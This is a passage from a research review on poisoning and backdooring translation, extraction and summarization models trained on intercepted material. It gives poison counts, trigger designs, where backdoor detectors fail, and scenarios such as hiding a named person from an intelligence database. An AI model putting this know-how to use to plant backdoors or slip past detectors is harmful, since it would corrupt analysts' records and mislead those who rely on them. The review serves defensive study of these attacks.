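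The formula is only approximate. It sets no minimum number of poisoned pairs, so it wrongly predicts that a single pair would always work when *k* is zero. It also understates the risk to common words. With 2,048 poisoned pairs in the large dataset, *q* would be 24 percent, but the model got 53 percent of the test sentences wrong. And when Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned and clean pairs, where *q* is always one half, the attack worked better with 1,024 of each than with 16 of each. The number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs seems to grow more slowly than the number of competing examples, but nobody has measured how much more slowly.

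Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same *task* can strengthen a backdoor. A service that wants to protect a particular name therefore has to count the clean pairs that contain the name, because even fifty thousand other translated messages don't help and might strengthen the backdoor.

### Back-translated text

*Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studied attackers who could write only one side of each translation pair. The model trained on 200,000 ordinary German–English pairs and, for back-translation, 200,000 English sentences that a machine had translated into German. The attackers poisoned the English sentences to make the trained model put a false or insulting word in front of a target, as in "dopey Albert Einstein".

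There were two variants. In the plain one, the machine usually translated the added word, which produced a correct pair and taught the model little. The other used only poisoned sentences where the machine had left out the added word, so every pair was a mistranslation. The table gives the results with 1,024 poisoned sentences.

| Target | Times in clean data | Added word | Times in clean data | Success, plain variant | Success, omission variant |
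|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 14 | madman | 6 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Albert Einstein | 21 | dopey | 1 | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| cigarette | 77 | wholesome | 4 | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| earth | 342 | flat | 293 | 2.6% | 40.1% |

"Van Gogh" was easy to attack and "earth" was hard, as competing clean examples would predict, but some of the gap has other causes. "Flat" was also a common word, with many correctly translated examples. The machine had also dropped "madman" from 19.4 percent of the plain variant's sentences but "flat" from only 3.1 percent, so the Van Gogh attack included about 200 true mistranslations and the earth attack about 30. In the omission variant, where that difference disappears, the gap between the two shrinks from 89 points to 53. Frequency is also an imperfect predictor, since Einstein was rarer than cigarettes but slightly harder to attack.

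Also, 1,024 poisoned sentences is a lot for a dataset this small. With 64, the plain variant worked less than 10 percent of the time on all four targets. A larger run used 5 million pairs and 5 million English sentences, and Einstein appeared 724 times in the clean data. There, 1,024 plain poisoned sentences succeeded in 0.7 percent of tests. The omission variant still worked, and it had a 43 percent success rate even after the team made the model train on the trusted pairs eight times as often as the rest. In the small dataset, the same defense helped only partly and lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points.

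The risk is greatest for a model that translates into the adversary's language, since captured messages would then take the place of the English sentences.

### From one language pair to another

Services often want one model for several languages, partly because the languages with the least training data can benefit from data in related languages. Poisoned data can also affect related languages. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024), Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a model on 98.78 million sentence pairs in English and five languages of South and Southeast Asia. They put 1,024 poisoned pairs into the Malay–Javanese data and none into the Indonesian–English data. The planted mistranslations appeared in 13 to 20 percent of Indonesian-to-English tests, because Malay and Indonesian share much of their vocabulary.

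The team compared kinds of trigger using 4,096 poisoned pairs. In Malay-to-Javanese translation, where the poison was, nonsense words worked 91 percent of the time, ordinary nouns 84 percent, ordinary adjectives 60 percent and numbers 36 percent. This is roughly the order one would expect if clean examples compete with poisoned ones. The spread into Indonesian–English partly followed the same pattern, with nouns that Malay doesn't use succeeding in 32 percent of tests and nouns used in both Malay and Indonesian in 19 percent. But nonsense words worked only 10 percent of the time there, which competition from clean examples can't explain. Adding more poison kept raising success in Malay–Javanese but made little difference in Indonesian–English.

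The poisoning did not spread between languages with different alphabets. Poisoning Tamil–Javanese pairs with Tamil trigger words made translation from Tamil into English wrong in about 62 percent of tests but did not affect translation from English into Indonesian. Arabic, Persian, Pashto and Urdu use versions of one script and share many words, and Arabic dialects share far more, so a model that covers several of them seems closer to the Malay case than to the Tamil one, though no one has tested this.

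Filtering did worse here than in German. The team used a standard tool to score how well the two halves of each pair matched, then discarded the lowest-scoring fifth of the data. Between 91 and nearly 100 percent of the poisoned pairs survived, more than the 80 percent that random deletion would have left. Wang and colleagues point out that few people can check sentence pairs in such languages by hand, and that the software for checking them is poor.

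### Clean training before and after the poison

The most encouraging result in this literature is that the effect of poison from an early stage of training faded after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues trained models on the talks data with 2 to 8,192 poisoned pairs, then fine-tuned them on 361,400 pairs of news commentary to which they had added correct examples of the target word. The average attack success rate afterwards never exceeded 3 percent.

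That figure is an average over 13 levels of poisoning, several of them too low to have worked in the first place, so it could hide a single run as high as 39 percent. The team had also removed the word "immigrant" from the news data before adding examples back. With four or fewer examples, the model could no longer produce the word at all. The attack failed in those runs for that reason, so they don't show that the poisoning was cured.

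Clean training before the poisoning gave very little protection. Even after a first stage with 8,192 correct examples, poisoned fine-tuning worked better than the same poison in a model trained from scratch. The team then fine-tuned the published contest winner, which had already been trained on tens of millions of pairs, on the talks data with 32 poisoned pairs. The resulting model mistranslated the word almost 80 percent of the time.

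A service would normally start from a good public model and fine-tune it on captured material, so the least trustworthy data comes last. Xu's results suggest adding a final stage of training on translations that the service's own linguists have verified and that include the sensitive words. Later results for language models are mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference, but clean training brought out a dormant behavior in the command-line agents of Hu and colleagues.

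### Tests on language-model translators

In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of model that a service would now use, which none of the three Melbourne studies did. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 Chinese–English pairs, using a form of LoRA and a single pass over the data. One hundred of the pairs had a meaningless string of letters in the source sentence and a fixed rude remark at the end of the translation. On two datasets, the model added the remark when translating 82 and 85 percent of new sentences containing the string. Subtler triggers, such as a pair of interjections or a particular sentence structure, worked 86 to 90 percent of the time with 200 to 500 poisoned pairs.

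A language model that translates can pick up a backdoor from about as many examples as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The experiment does not establish a minimum, because the team did not try fewer than 100 pairs. It also provides little evidence about backdoors that change a name in a translation, because the trigger strings had few or no competing examples and any analyst would notice a rude sentence added to a translation.

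The nearest test of competition in a modern language model is *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025), which continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on texts that stated 52 facts either correctly or falsely. When 10 percent of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the texts were false, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. True statements reduced the effect of the false ones. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so these runs cannot separate the effect of the number of false texts from the effect of their share.

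Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones. They gave every fact the same exposure during this training, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps from how the models had stored the facts earlier. The result suggests that rare items are not always the most vulnerable and that word frequency is not a full measure of risk.

A model's existing knowledge seems to offer partial protection at best. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a model on false answers to questions and then asked each question in several ways. Of the facts the model had known beforehand, it still gave the right answer at least some of the time for about half, but always gave it for only 12.2 percent. Of the facts it had not known, it gave the false answer for 55.6 percent and the right one for 7.1 percent. A general model knows how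 to translate "Baghdad" but has probably never seen the nickname of a district commander, so a false translation of the nickname may be easier to implant.

The evidence is mixed on whether poisoned behavior spreads between languages. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, fine-tuned multilingual chat models on instructions in 12 languages, with 5,000 examples of each. Poisoning a fifth of the Portuguese and Vietnamese examples made BLOOM, an open model with 7.1 billion weights, produce a hateful reply in 71 percent of tests on average across the languages. The trigger was translated into each language for testing, so the behavior followed the phrase's meaning rather than its spelling, unlike with the Tamil poison. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack in a simpler form on other models, with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 in English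 or Chinese, but the behavior largely failed to spread between languages. Neither study tested translation.

### Names, places and code words

Captured material contains many words that almost nobody else writes down, such as nicknames, names of hamlets, and private names for workshops or routes. These are often the words an analyst most needs, and they have the fewest clean examples to compete with poisoned ones.

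If a village appears in 12 of 50,000 machine-translated messages, and an adversary gets the labeling model to translate its name as that of a different village in 30 more, the wrong name outnumbers the right one by more than two to one. The other 49,958 messages don't contain the name, so training on them won't correct the error. Doing the same to a word with 6,000 clean examples would take thousands of mistranslations.

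Reviewers are also least able to detect poisoning when a nickname appears only in poisoned messages. A reviewer who finds "illegal immigrants" where the German has only "immigrants" can compare it with thousands of other translations and see that something is off. But the poisoned translations of the nickname all agree with each other, so a consistency check would pass them. Xu and colleagues suggest searching for unusual or hostile words next to sensitive names. That would catch an added insult, but one village name substituted for another looks ordinary.

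Adding general Arabic text to the training data protects the translation of an ordinary word against poisoning, but it would make code words harder to translate correctly. If fighters call themselves "guests", the thousands of clean sentences about real guests all teach the innocent translation, which is the one the adversary wants. The examples that would help are the few in which a linguist recognized the private meaning and translated the word accordingly.

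The obvious remedy is to add verified pairs for the words that matter, but this can take a lot of translation. A service that wanted 50 verified pairs for each of 500 names, at 20 words a pair, would need half a million words, or 250 working days for one translator at 2,000 words a day. It could save time by writing English sentences around each name and translating them by machine, as Xu and colleagues did to get more than 4,000 clean pairs for "help refugees", but somebody would have to check how the machine spells the names. Fifty is also an arbitrary number. In the small German dataset, 16 clean pairs for "immigrant" only doubled the amount of poison the attack needed.

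## Extraction models

Extraction models turn text into database entries, so an analyst sees an error only as a wrong or empty field. Errors in a translation can be easier to catch because the analyst can notice an odd sentence. Researchers have put backdoors in hundreds of extraction models, mainly to test software that detects tampering, but they did not look for the smallest amount of poisoned data that would work.

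### From a message to a record

Suppose a service intercepts the message "Yusuf met Karim at the Harn bakery on Friday and gave him the keys." The extraction model first marks each name and its type, a step called named-entity recognition. Yusuf and Karim are people, the Harn bakery is a place, and Friday is a date. Relation extraction then links the names to each other, and event extraction collects the results into a record.

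| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Meeting |
| People | Yusuf, Karim |
| Place | Harn bakery |
| Date | Friday |
| Link | Yusuf gave keys to Karim |
| Source | Message 4117 |

Many entity models are classifiers that give every word a label, such as "person", "place" or "none". If *y*ₜ is the correct label for the word at position *t* in message *x*, training lowers

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*)

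To hide Karim, an attacker has to make the model label his name "none", which is already the right label for most words.

A language model can instead write out the whole record as text. It learns to do this from pairs of messages and records, as a translation model learns from pairs of sentences. The survey *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (2023) lists work on fine-tuning language models for relation extraction and a project that used large models to train a smaller one to recognize the names of endangered species. As with translation, the smaller model would learn the larger models' mistakes.

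### What the analyst would see

Poisoning could cause several kinds of error in the record of Yusuf's meeting.

| Error | What the model does | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed name | Leaves out Karim | Yusuf was at the bakery, apparently alone. A search for Karim returns nothing. |
| Wrong type | Marks Karim as an organization | Karim is missing from the list of people and appears among companies and groups. |
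| False link | Records that Karim gave the keys to Yusuf | The record is complete and looks normal. |

A missed name is the hardest error to notice, because the search result is the same as if nobody had mentioned Karim. A false link at least comes with a source number, so an analyst can open the message and see the mistake.

Standard accuracy tests would hardly register a missing man. Testers usually score extraction models by F1, which penalizes both missed names and false ones:

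F1 = 2*c* / (*m* + *n*)

Here *c* is the number of names the model marked correctly, *m* is the number it marked in total, and *n* is the number in the text. Suppose a test set contains 5,000 names and the model marks 5,000, 4,500 of them correctly. Its F1 is 0.900. If a backdoor then makes the model miss 12 mentions of one man that it had marked correctly, the score falls to 0.899.

Hiding someone completely requires a very reliable backdoor. If 20 messages name Karim and the model has an independent 90 percent chance of missing his name in each, the chance that he disappears from the database is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. On average, two mentions would get through. That might still satisfy an adversary, since a man who appears twice looks less important than one who appears 20 times. Inserting a false link is easier because it needs to enter the database only once. If the model has an independent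 5 percent chance of inserting it in each of the 20 messages, the chance of at least one false record is 64 percent.

### The TrojAI models

The largest set of backdoored extraction models comes from TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. The program began in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted its competitions, in which research teams submitted software meant to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 trained models across all types of AI, about half of them with backdoors.

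TrojAI assumed that an organization had received a finished model from someone else and had to decide whether to trust it. Finding poisoned examples in a dataset was outside the program's scope. A service that trains its own extractor on captured material has both the data and the model, so it can do more checks than TrojAI's participants could.

The first extraction round, in May 2021, used 960 entity models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2021) describes the 384 in the test set, half of which had a backdoor. Two later rounds, in September 2021 and August 2023, covered extractive question answering, in which a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. A service could use such a model to fill database fields by asking who attended the meeting mentioned in each message or where it took place.

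NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022* documents another round that included extraction. The round combined entity recognition, question answering and film review classification, and did not involve summarizing text despite its name. The triggers were single words, such as "standard", or phrases, such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany". The evaluators chose triggers with some meaning because a random word would stand out more in a coherent sentence.

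In the entity models, the trigger changed the type of a name. A "global" trigger changed every name of the chosen type in the text, such as turning all people into organizations. A "local" trigger, placed directly before a name, changed only that name. Some global triggers worked only in one part of the text, such as the first half. In the question-answering models, the trigger made the model either report that the passage contained no answer or give the trigger as the answer.

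These behaviors cover two of the three errors in the invented record. The entity triggers made models assign wrong types, and the empty answers resemble a missed name. No trigger in the January 2022 round made a model invent a link between two people.

The evaluators also put trigger text into some clean models' data, and into the wrong part of the text for some backdoored models. In both cases they left the correct output unchanged, so a detector could not succeed just by finding a word the model had often seen.

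TrojAI's models provide little evidence of how much poison an attacker needs, because the evaluators released only those whose backdoors worked well. In the January 2022 round, an entity model had to reach an F1 above 0.8 on ordinary text, and a backdoored one also had to score above 0.95 at producing the attacker's intended output when the text contained the trigger. The evaluators could use as much poison as they needed to reach those scores. In their analysis of the September 2021 round, Reese and colleagues divide the models at 3,108 poisoned training examples, and about 30 percent of the results in that comparison come from models trained on at least that many. The 3,108 figure is at least 34 times the number of examples it took to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch languages, but it reflects how much poison the evaluators chose to use, not the minimum needed.

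### How well the detectors did

Reese and colleagues score detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The averages below overstate how well detectors did overall because they include only those that passed a quality threshold, which the analysts lowered for the September 2021 round. The last column shows the detectors' accuracy on the group of models where they did worst.

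| Round | Average ROC-AUC | Hardest group of models | Correct verdicts in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, May 2021 | 0.896 | One type of word trigger ("word1") | 47% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.884 | Trigger in the passage | 74% |
| Mixed tasks, January 2022 | 0.880 | Phrase triggers in entity models | 32% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.935 | A small model design, TinyRoBERTa | 74% |

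Detectors with a good average could therefore still have a serious weakness. In the May 2021 round, the hardest group contained about 48 models, an eighth of the test set, and the detectors missed more than half of them. The 32 percent in the January 2022 round is based on only about 17 models. The trigger type that detectors handled worst also changed between rounds, and in August 2023 the type of trigger made almost no difference.

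Local triggers are the closest match to what an adversary would use to protect one person. In the May 2021 round, the detectors correctly classified 74 percent of the models with local triggers, compared with 88 percent of all other models, including clean ones. In September 2021, triggers in the passage, which an adversary can write, were harder to detect than triggers in the analyst's question, which an adversary can't.

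Models trained with more poisoned examples were not easier to detect. In the September 2021 round, the detectors correctly classified 88 percent of the models with fewer than 3,108 poisoned training examples and 78 percent of those with more. In the entity round, the fraction of examples with triggers had almost no effect on detection.

The August 2023 detectors did nearly as well when a backdoor worked only some of the time. Researchers tested them on question-answering models that the evaluators had rejected because their backdoors were too weak. Most of these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on text with the trigger, below the 0.75 required for the competition. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

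That result may not hold for the larger language models a service would use today. When researchers repeated the test on 12 language models with weaker backdoors, four detectors that were perfect on strong backdoors did worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an October 2024 round on instruction-tuned language models, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6.

### False content and a changed model

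An adversary can also corrupt a database without changing the extraction model. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, showed how to do this with fake reports about hacking. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports about hacking groups, then gave it the first sentences of genuine reports and had it write false continuations.

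Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 genuine and 28 fake samples without looking anything up. They rated 79 percent of the fakes (220 of 280) and 74 percent of the genuine samples (206 of 280) as true. They tended to believe what they read, and found the fakes no less convincing than the real reports. The fakes they caught tended to contain more language errors, which a current model would make far less often.

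The team then fed an already trained extraction system a fake report about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers broke into many organizations through a company's network-monitoring software. One component of the system labeled "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack methods, and another linked both to the hack. When the team queried the database for the methods the SolarWinds attackers had used, two of the four answers came from the fake report.

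The extraction system had worked correctly, since those phrases were in the text. Ranade and colleagues call this data poisoning. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), a survey, also uses that term and says such attacks contaminate training data. But Ranade and colleagues did not retrain the extractor. Their experiment shows that false reports can put false entries in a database, and gives no evidence about how many poisoned examples would change a model.

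A service needs to respond differently to a false message and a backdoored extraction model. If Yusuf falsely writes that he met Hamid, a sound model will record the meeting as he described it, and deleting both the message and the record removes the lie. A backdoored model can misreport a truthful message, even from someone who knows nothing of the adversary's plan, and it can repeat the error after that record is deleted. Comparing a record with its source message can usually distinguish the two cases, although a mismatch may also be an ordinary mistake.

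Checking the reputation of sources helps only with false content. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposed a reputation engine to verify information that an attacker might have added to public sources. This check would not catch a poisoned model's errors, because the model may misreport a message from a reliable source. It would also struggle with planted letters in captured material, because their author may really be the supply officer he appears to be.

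If a service trains a model on its own database, false content in the database can corrupt the model. A common shortcut is to label training text automatically by treating every sentence that contains two names linked in the database as an example of that link. A false link from one planted letter could then produce wrong labels for many sentences that other people wrote. Ranade and colleagues list corrupted models among the possible effects of fake reports, but did not test for them. They expected attacks on secret data to come mostly from insiders. With captured material, the adversary needs no insider, because the service itself collects the adversary's text.

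### How many poisoned examples it might take

None of these extraction experiments kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the size of the dataset. Applying Souly and colleagues' near-constant count of poisoned examples to extraction models is therefore an extrapolation.

Backdoor research also seems much scarcer on extraction than on classifying whole texts, and some extraction work involves no poisoned examples. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) attacks entity recognition by tampering with the tokenizer, so it has no poison count. An adversary who can reach the model only through seized letters could not carry out this attack.

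The extrapolation is most plausible for a language model that writes out records and learns from wrong ones, because it is trained the same way as the models in the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments, where 50 to 90 examples were enough. That many sentences would be 0.2 to 0.4 percent of CoNLL-2003, the collection of 22,137 news sentences used to train the entity models of the January 2022 round.

There are also reasons to expect a higher number. The GPT-3.5-Turbo trigger never appeared in clean text, whereas a person's name may appear in many correctly labeled messages. If the service's analysts label the names themselves, the adversary has to work with correct labels, and attacks of that kind took many more examples in the tests on classifiers. For instance, the adversary could plant letters about a shop called Karim, which analysts would correctly label as an organization. The model might then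 give a man called Karim the same label, but the surrounding words would often make the difference clear.

It is also unclear whether to count documents or labels. A letter that names Karim five times gives a word-labeling model five labels for his name, so ten such letters would provide 50. But the five labels from one letter would normally reach the model in the same batch, and the German-switching backdoor in Pythia needed more poisoned examples in total when they were concentrated in fewer batches. Ten letters with five mentions each might therefore have less effect than 50 letters with one mention each.

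## Summarization models

A summary leaves out most of its source, so it can mislead without containing a false statement. Ten poisoned examples among a thousand have been enough to make models insert a chosen word into their answers, but those models were writing poems and stories. In tests on summaries, 25 poisoned examples were plenty in one study, while 100 did little in another. Much of this difference is probably due to how many clean summaries of the same kind were in the training data.

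### Why a slanted summary can score well

Suppose a service intercepts the message "Karim took eleven crates to the mill on Tuesday. One fell and hurt two boys." An analyst writes a reference summary: "Karim moved eleven crates to the mill, and an accident injured two boys." Testers often compare a model's summary with a reference by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If the reference has *r* words, the model's summary has *s*, and they share *o*, then

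ROUGE-1 = 2*o* / (*r* + *s*)

This is the F1 formula for extraction models, applied to words instead of names.

| Model's summary | Slant | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two boys got hurt while Karim was moving crates to the mill. | None | 0.56 |
| Workers moved eleven crates to the mill, and an accident injured two boys. | Omits Karim | 0.92 |
| Karim moved some supplies to the mill, and an accident injured two boys. | Softens "eleven crates" | 0.85 |
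| Karim moved eleven crates of flour to the mill, and an accident injured two boys. | Adds a false detail | 0.93 |

The only faithful summary in the table gets the lowest score because it uses different words. An analyst could catch the slanted summaries by opening the message, but summaries are meant to save that work.

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) pointed out that a backdoored classifier has to give a wrong answer, since a film review is either positive or negative. A long text, however, has many acceptable summaries, and an attacker can train a model to prefer the ones that suit him.

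### Favorable summaries when a name appears

To test this, they trained BART, a summarization model with 140 million weights, on 204,045 BBC news articles. They also made a copy of each article in which a trigger word, usually "Bolshevik", replaced a name. On the copies, training rewarded summaries that a separate sentiment classifier rated as positive and that stayed close to the original summary. On the unaltered articles, it rewarded ordinary summaries.

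The classifier rated 65.3 percent of the new summaries positive when the article contained the trigger, compared with 41.2 percent for an untampered model. Without the trigger, the rate was 40.3 percent. ROUGE-1, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. One slanted summary, about a "badass lion" that had escaped from a park, scored slightly higher than the untampered model's version. But the same classifier was also used to guide the training, so part of the gain in positive ratings may come from wording that scores well on it.

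Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar effect on short chat conversations, the closest of their datasets to intercepted messages, where the share of positive summaries rose from 52.3 to 75.8 percent. The same method also shifted the sentiment of a German-to-English translation model's output, but the model's BLEU score fell by 7.3 points. They attribute that drop partly to the shorter texts, in which one changed word can alter the meaning.

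In these experiments, the attackers controlled the whole training process. In a version that relied on data poisoning alone, they had the slanted model write summaries of articles containing the trigger, kept 79,960 of them, and added these to the clean set. A new model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries 53.7 percent of the time, and the gain was about half that of the original attack. The poison made up 28 percent of the dataset, so the experiment does not show how few poisoned documents would be enough.

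An adversary would usually want its people to look harmless. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) also gave the attacker control of training, and found positive slants harder to implant than negative ones in chat models' answers about chosen topics. In the BART experiments, by contrast, the positive slant gained 24 points and the negative slant 15.

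### Ten examples of a poisoned task

In task-level poisoning, the task itself activates the behavior, so the attacker needs no trigger. For the *PoisonForge* benchmark, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights. Each training set had 1,000 clean examples (50 from each of 20 ordinary tasks) and 10 poisoned examples of a different task. The main target task was writing a poem from a title.

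GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers, each of which included a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In half of the set-ups, the word was always the same, such as "Guatemala". In the others, it could be any word from a category, such as the countries of Central America. The word appeared either once or five times in each answer. The team then counted how many answers to 500 new requests contained the word or one from its category.

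Across all models and set-ups, the average success rate was 38.8 percent for answers of about 500 words. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70 percent in the set-up that worked best on them, and the highest rate was 91.5 percent. An attacker who can't test the victim's model won't know which set-up that is, so the average is the better guide to the risk. That average may be somewhat inflated, because some poems would mention birds even without poisoning.

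The word appeared in only 0.47 percent of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. A service that tested its model on unrelated tasks would therefore not have detected the poisoning.

Training went through the data six times, so the ten examples amounted to 60 exposures. Repeating the word helped the attack most. With a fixed word, average success rose from 26.0 percent when each poisoned answer contained it once to 57.7 percent when each contained it five times. Model size made no consistent difference, unlike in Bowen and colleagues' experiments. The clean set always had 1,000 examples, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share.

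Success also depended on how much freedom the task left the model.

| Task | Average length of the request | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poem from a title | 3 words | 38.8% |
| Story from a short account of an event | 35 words | 22.0% |
| Story that must include given facts | 56 words | 12.3% |
| Dialogue | 126 words | 17.1% |

Longer answers were harder to poison. With one mention of a fixed word, average success in the poem task fell from 33.7 percent at 100 words to 26.0 percent at 500 and 11.4 percent at 1,000. But length was not reliable protection. In one model, placing the word near the start of each poisoned answer raised success at 1,000 words from 13 to 46 percent for a year and from 15 to 56 percent for a place.

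None of these tasks was summarization, so any conclusion about summaries is an inference. Summaries should be easier to poison because they are short, but harder because the source text limits what they can plausibly contain.

The main runs computed the loss on the answers alone. When Sun and colleagues computed it on the requests as well, the attack's average success in three models fell from 38.6 to 17.7 percent, though the drop ranged from 7 points in one model to 33 in another. With captured material, this protection has a drawback, because training on the requests amounts to some continued pretraining on the adversary's text.

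The other choice, adjusting all the weights instead of using LoRA, cut average success from 43.1 to 4.7 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in fewer weights. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher rate reduces the number of poisoned examples an attack needs.

### Clean examples of the same task

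The ten poisoned poems were the only poems in the training data, so they had no clean poems to compete with. This may help explain why ten examples had an effect, when the unauthorized-command backdoor took 750 or more. A service's summarizer would train on thousands of clean summaries, which would compete with the poisoned ones. By the formula in the translation section, ten poisoned summaries among 1,000 clean ones would produce the unwanted output about 1 percent of the time, unless something set the poisoned messages apart.

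Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, tested the effect of mixing poisoned examples with clean ones. They fine-tuned three older summarization models on 2,000 examples, either news stories or scientific papers, and altered between 50 and 1,000 of the reference summaries. In one version, they used GPT-3.5 to reverse the sentiment of each altered summary. The attack had no trigger, so it was meant to affect every summary the model wrote.

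With 100 altered summaries, or 5 percent of the data, the models changed only slightly. The researchers also chose examples that strongly influenced one model and used them to poison another. With 200 altered summaries, the second model reversed the sentiment in 6 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the models and the dataset. With 400, a fifth of the data, it did so in 34 to 80 percent. As in translation, the poison had more effect than its share of the data would suggest.

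Reversing the sentiment of every summary is easy to notice. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) added a subtler attack, using a language model to change one fact in each poisoned summary, such as a name, date or number. They tested nine models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 5 to 20 percent of the training data poisoned. Even in a set of 5,000 examples, 5 percent is 250 false summaries, far more than the ten poems.

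In both studies, poisoning had the unintended side effect of making models copy more sentences from the source instead of rephrasing them. In the 2024 experiments, BART began doing this with 150 altered summaries. Copying may look like accuracy to an analyst, but with captured material it also passes on more of the adversary's wording.

A trigger lets an attacker avoid most of this competition. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested this with models that describe computer programs in plain language. The team put 20 poisoned examples into datasets of 100,000 to 300,000. They then moved to the full set of 454,451, where 20 examples are 0.004 percent, using only the combinations of model and trigger that still had some success. The need to drop the others suggests that 20 examples did not work equally well for every combination. A fixed trigger usually worked better than one that varied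 from example to example.

### Summaries written by another model

Training a small model (the student) on summaries written by a larger one (the teacher) is a form of distillation. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning the teacher's training data would also affect the student.

The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. It trained on 10,000 examples, 25 of them poisoned. Each poisoned example summarized a product review and also recommended an invented company, Gibble. The teacher then answered 5,000 new requests, including 500 for product-review summaries, and a student with 2 billion weights trained on its answers.

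The teacher promoted Gibble in 69.4 percent of its product-review summaries and the student in 76.9 percent. Neither promoted it in tests of other tasks, including summaries of articles and film reviews. The teacher's and student's tasks did not overlap, so there were no clean examples of the same task to offset the 25 poisoned summaries, as was also the case with the ten poems.

The student's higher rate could be chance, since results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, but students also exceeded their teachers in other pairs of models. At the teacher's rate, about 350 of the 500 product-review summaries used to train the student would have promoted Gibble, compared with 25 in the teacher's own training data. Finding and deleting those 25 would not have removed the 350 from the student's data.

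The team also tested an addition with no fixed wording, in which summaries of recipe reviews suggested a meat dish. The teacher made such a suggestion 46.8 percent of the time and the student 72.4 percent. Training updated all of these models' weights, so avoiding LoRA does not reliably stop such an attack.

Testing the teacher could also miss a problem that appears later in the student. When Chaudhari and colleagues spread 50 poisoned examples across many tasks, the teacher promoted Gibble in 5.6 percent of its answers on unfamiliar tasks, and the student did so in 33.4 percent.

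In these experiments, the attacker wrote the teacher's poisoned answers. With captured material, the bad summaries would probably have to come from a misled labeling model. If the service fine-tuned a teacher on those summaries and then distilled it, a few early mistakes could grow in the same way.

### Leaving something out

The poisoned summaries in these studies added something, changed a fact or reversed the tone. None of the experiments trained a summarizer to leave out a chosen person, which is probably what an adversary would want most. Omission may take more examples, because an attacker can't strengthen it by repetition within a single answer. Repeating an added word five times in one answer roughly doubled success in PoisonForge.

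An adversary can also cause omissions without poisoning anything, because summarizers favor the beginning of a text. In a 2024 study, Thota and Nilizadeh moved an opening sentence to the end of news documents and measured how often it still appeared in the summary. The rate fell from 93 to 29 percent for GPT-3.5, from 91 to 35 percent for Claude Sonnet, and from 95 to 16 percent for Gemini. These were 2024 chat models, and newer ones may do better, but someone who expects a letter to be captured could still put the important sentence last.

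Poisoning seems to make a summarizer more likely to drop an opening sentence when its wording changes slightly. In their 2026 study, Thota and Nilizadeh made small changes to opening sentences, such as misspellings and synonyms. On average, clean models then left those sentences out about four times as often as they had without the changes. Models with a tenth of their training data poisoned left them out about nine times as often, although the poisoned summaries reversed the tone or added abuse and were not designed to omit anything.

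## An Israeli model trained on intercepts, and an estimate of the numbers

An adversary who plants text has little control over how much of it reaches a model, which depends on what an intelligence service collects, trains on and filters out. The fullest public account of a service training a language model on intercepts comes from Israel. Nobody has reported that the model was poisoned, but the account gives some idea of how much intercepted text a service might use.

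### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had trained a large language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. They worked with reporters at two Israeli outlets. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* describes the project in detail.

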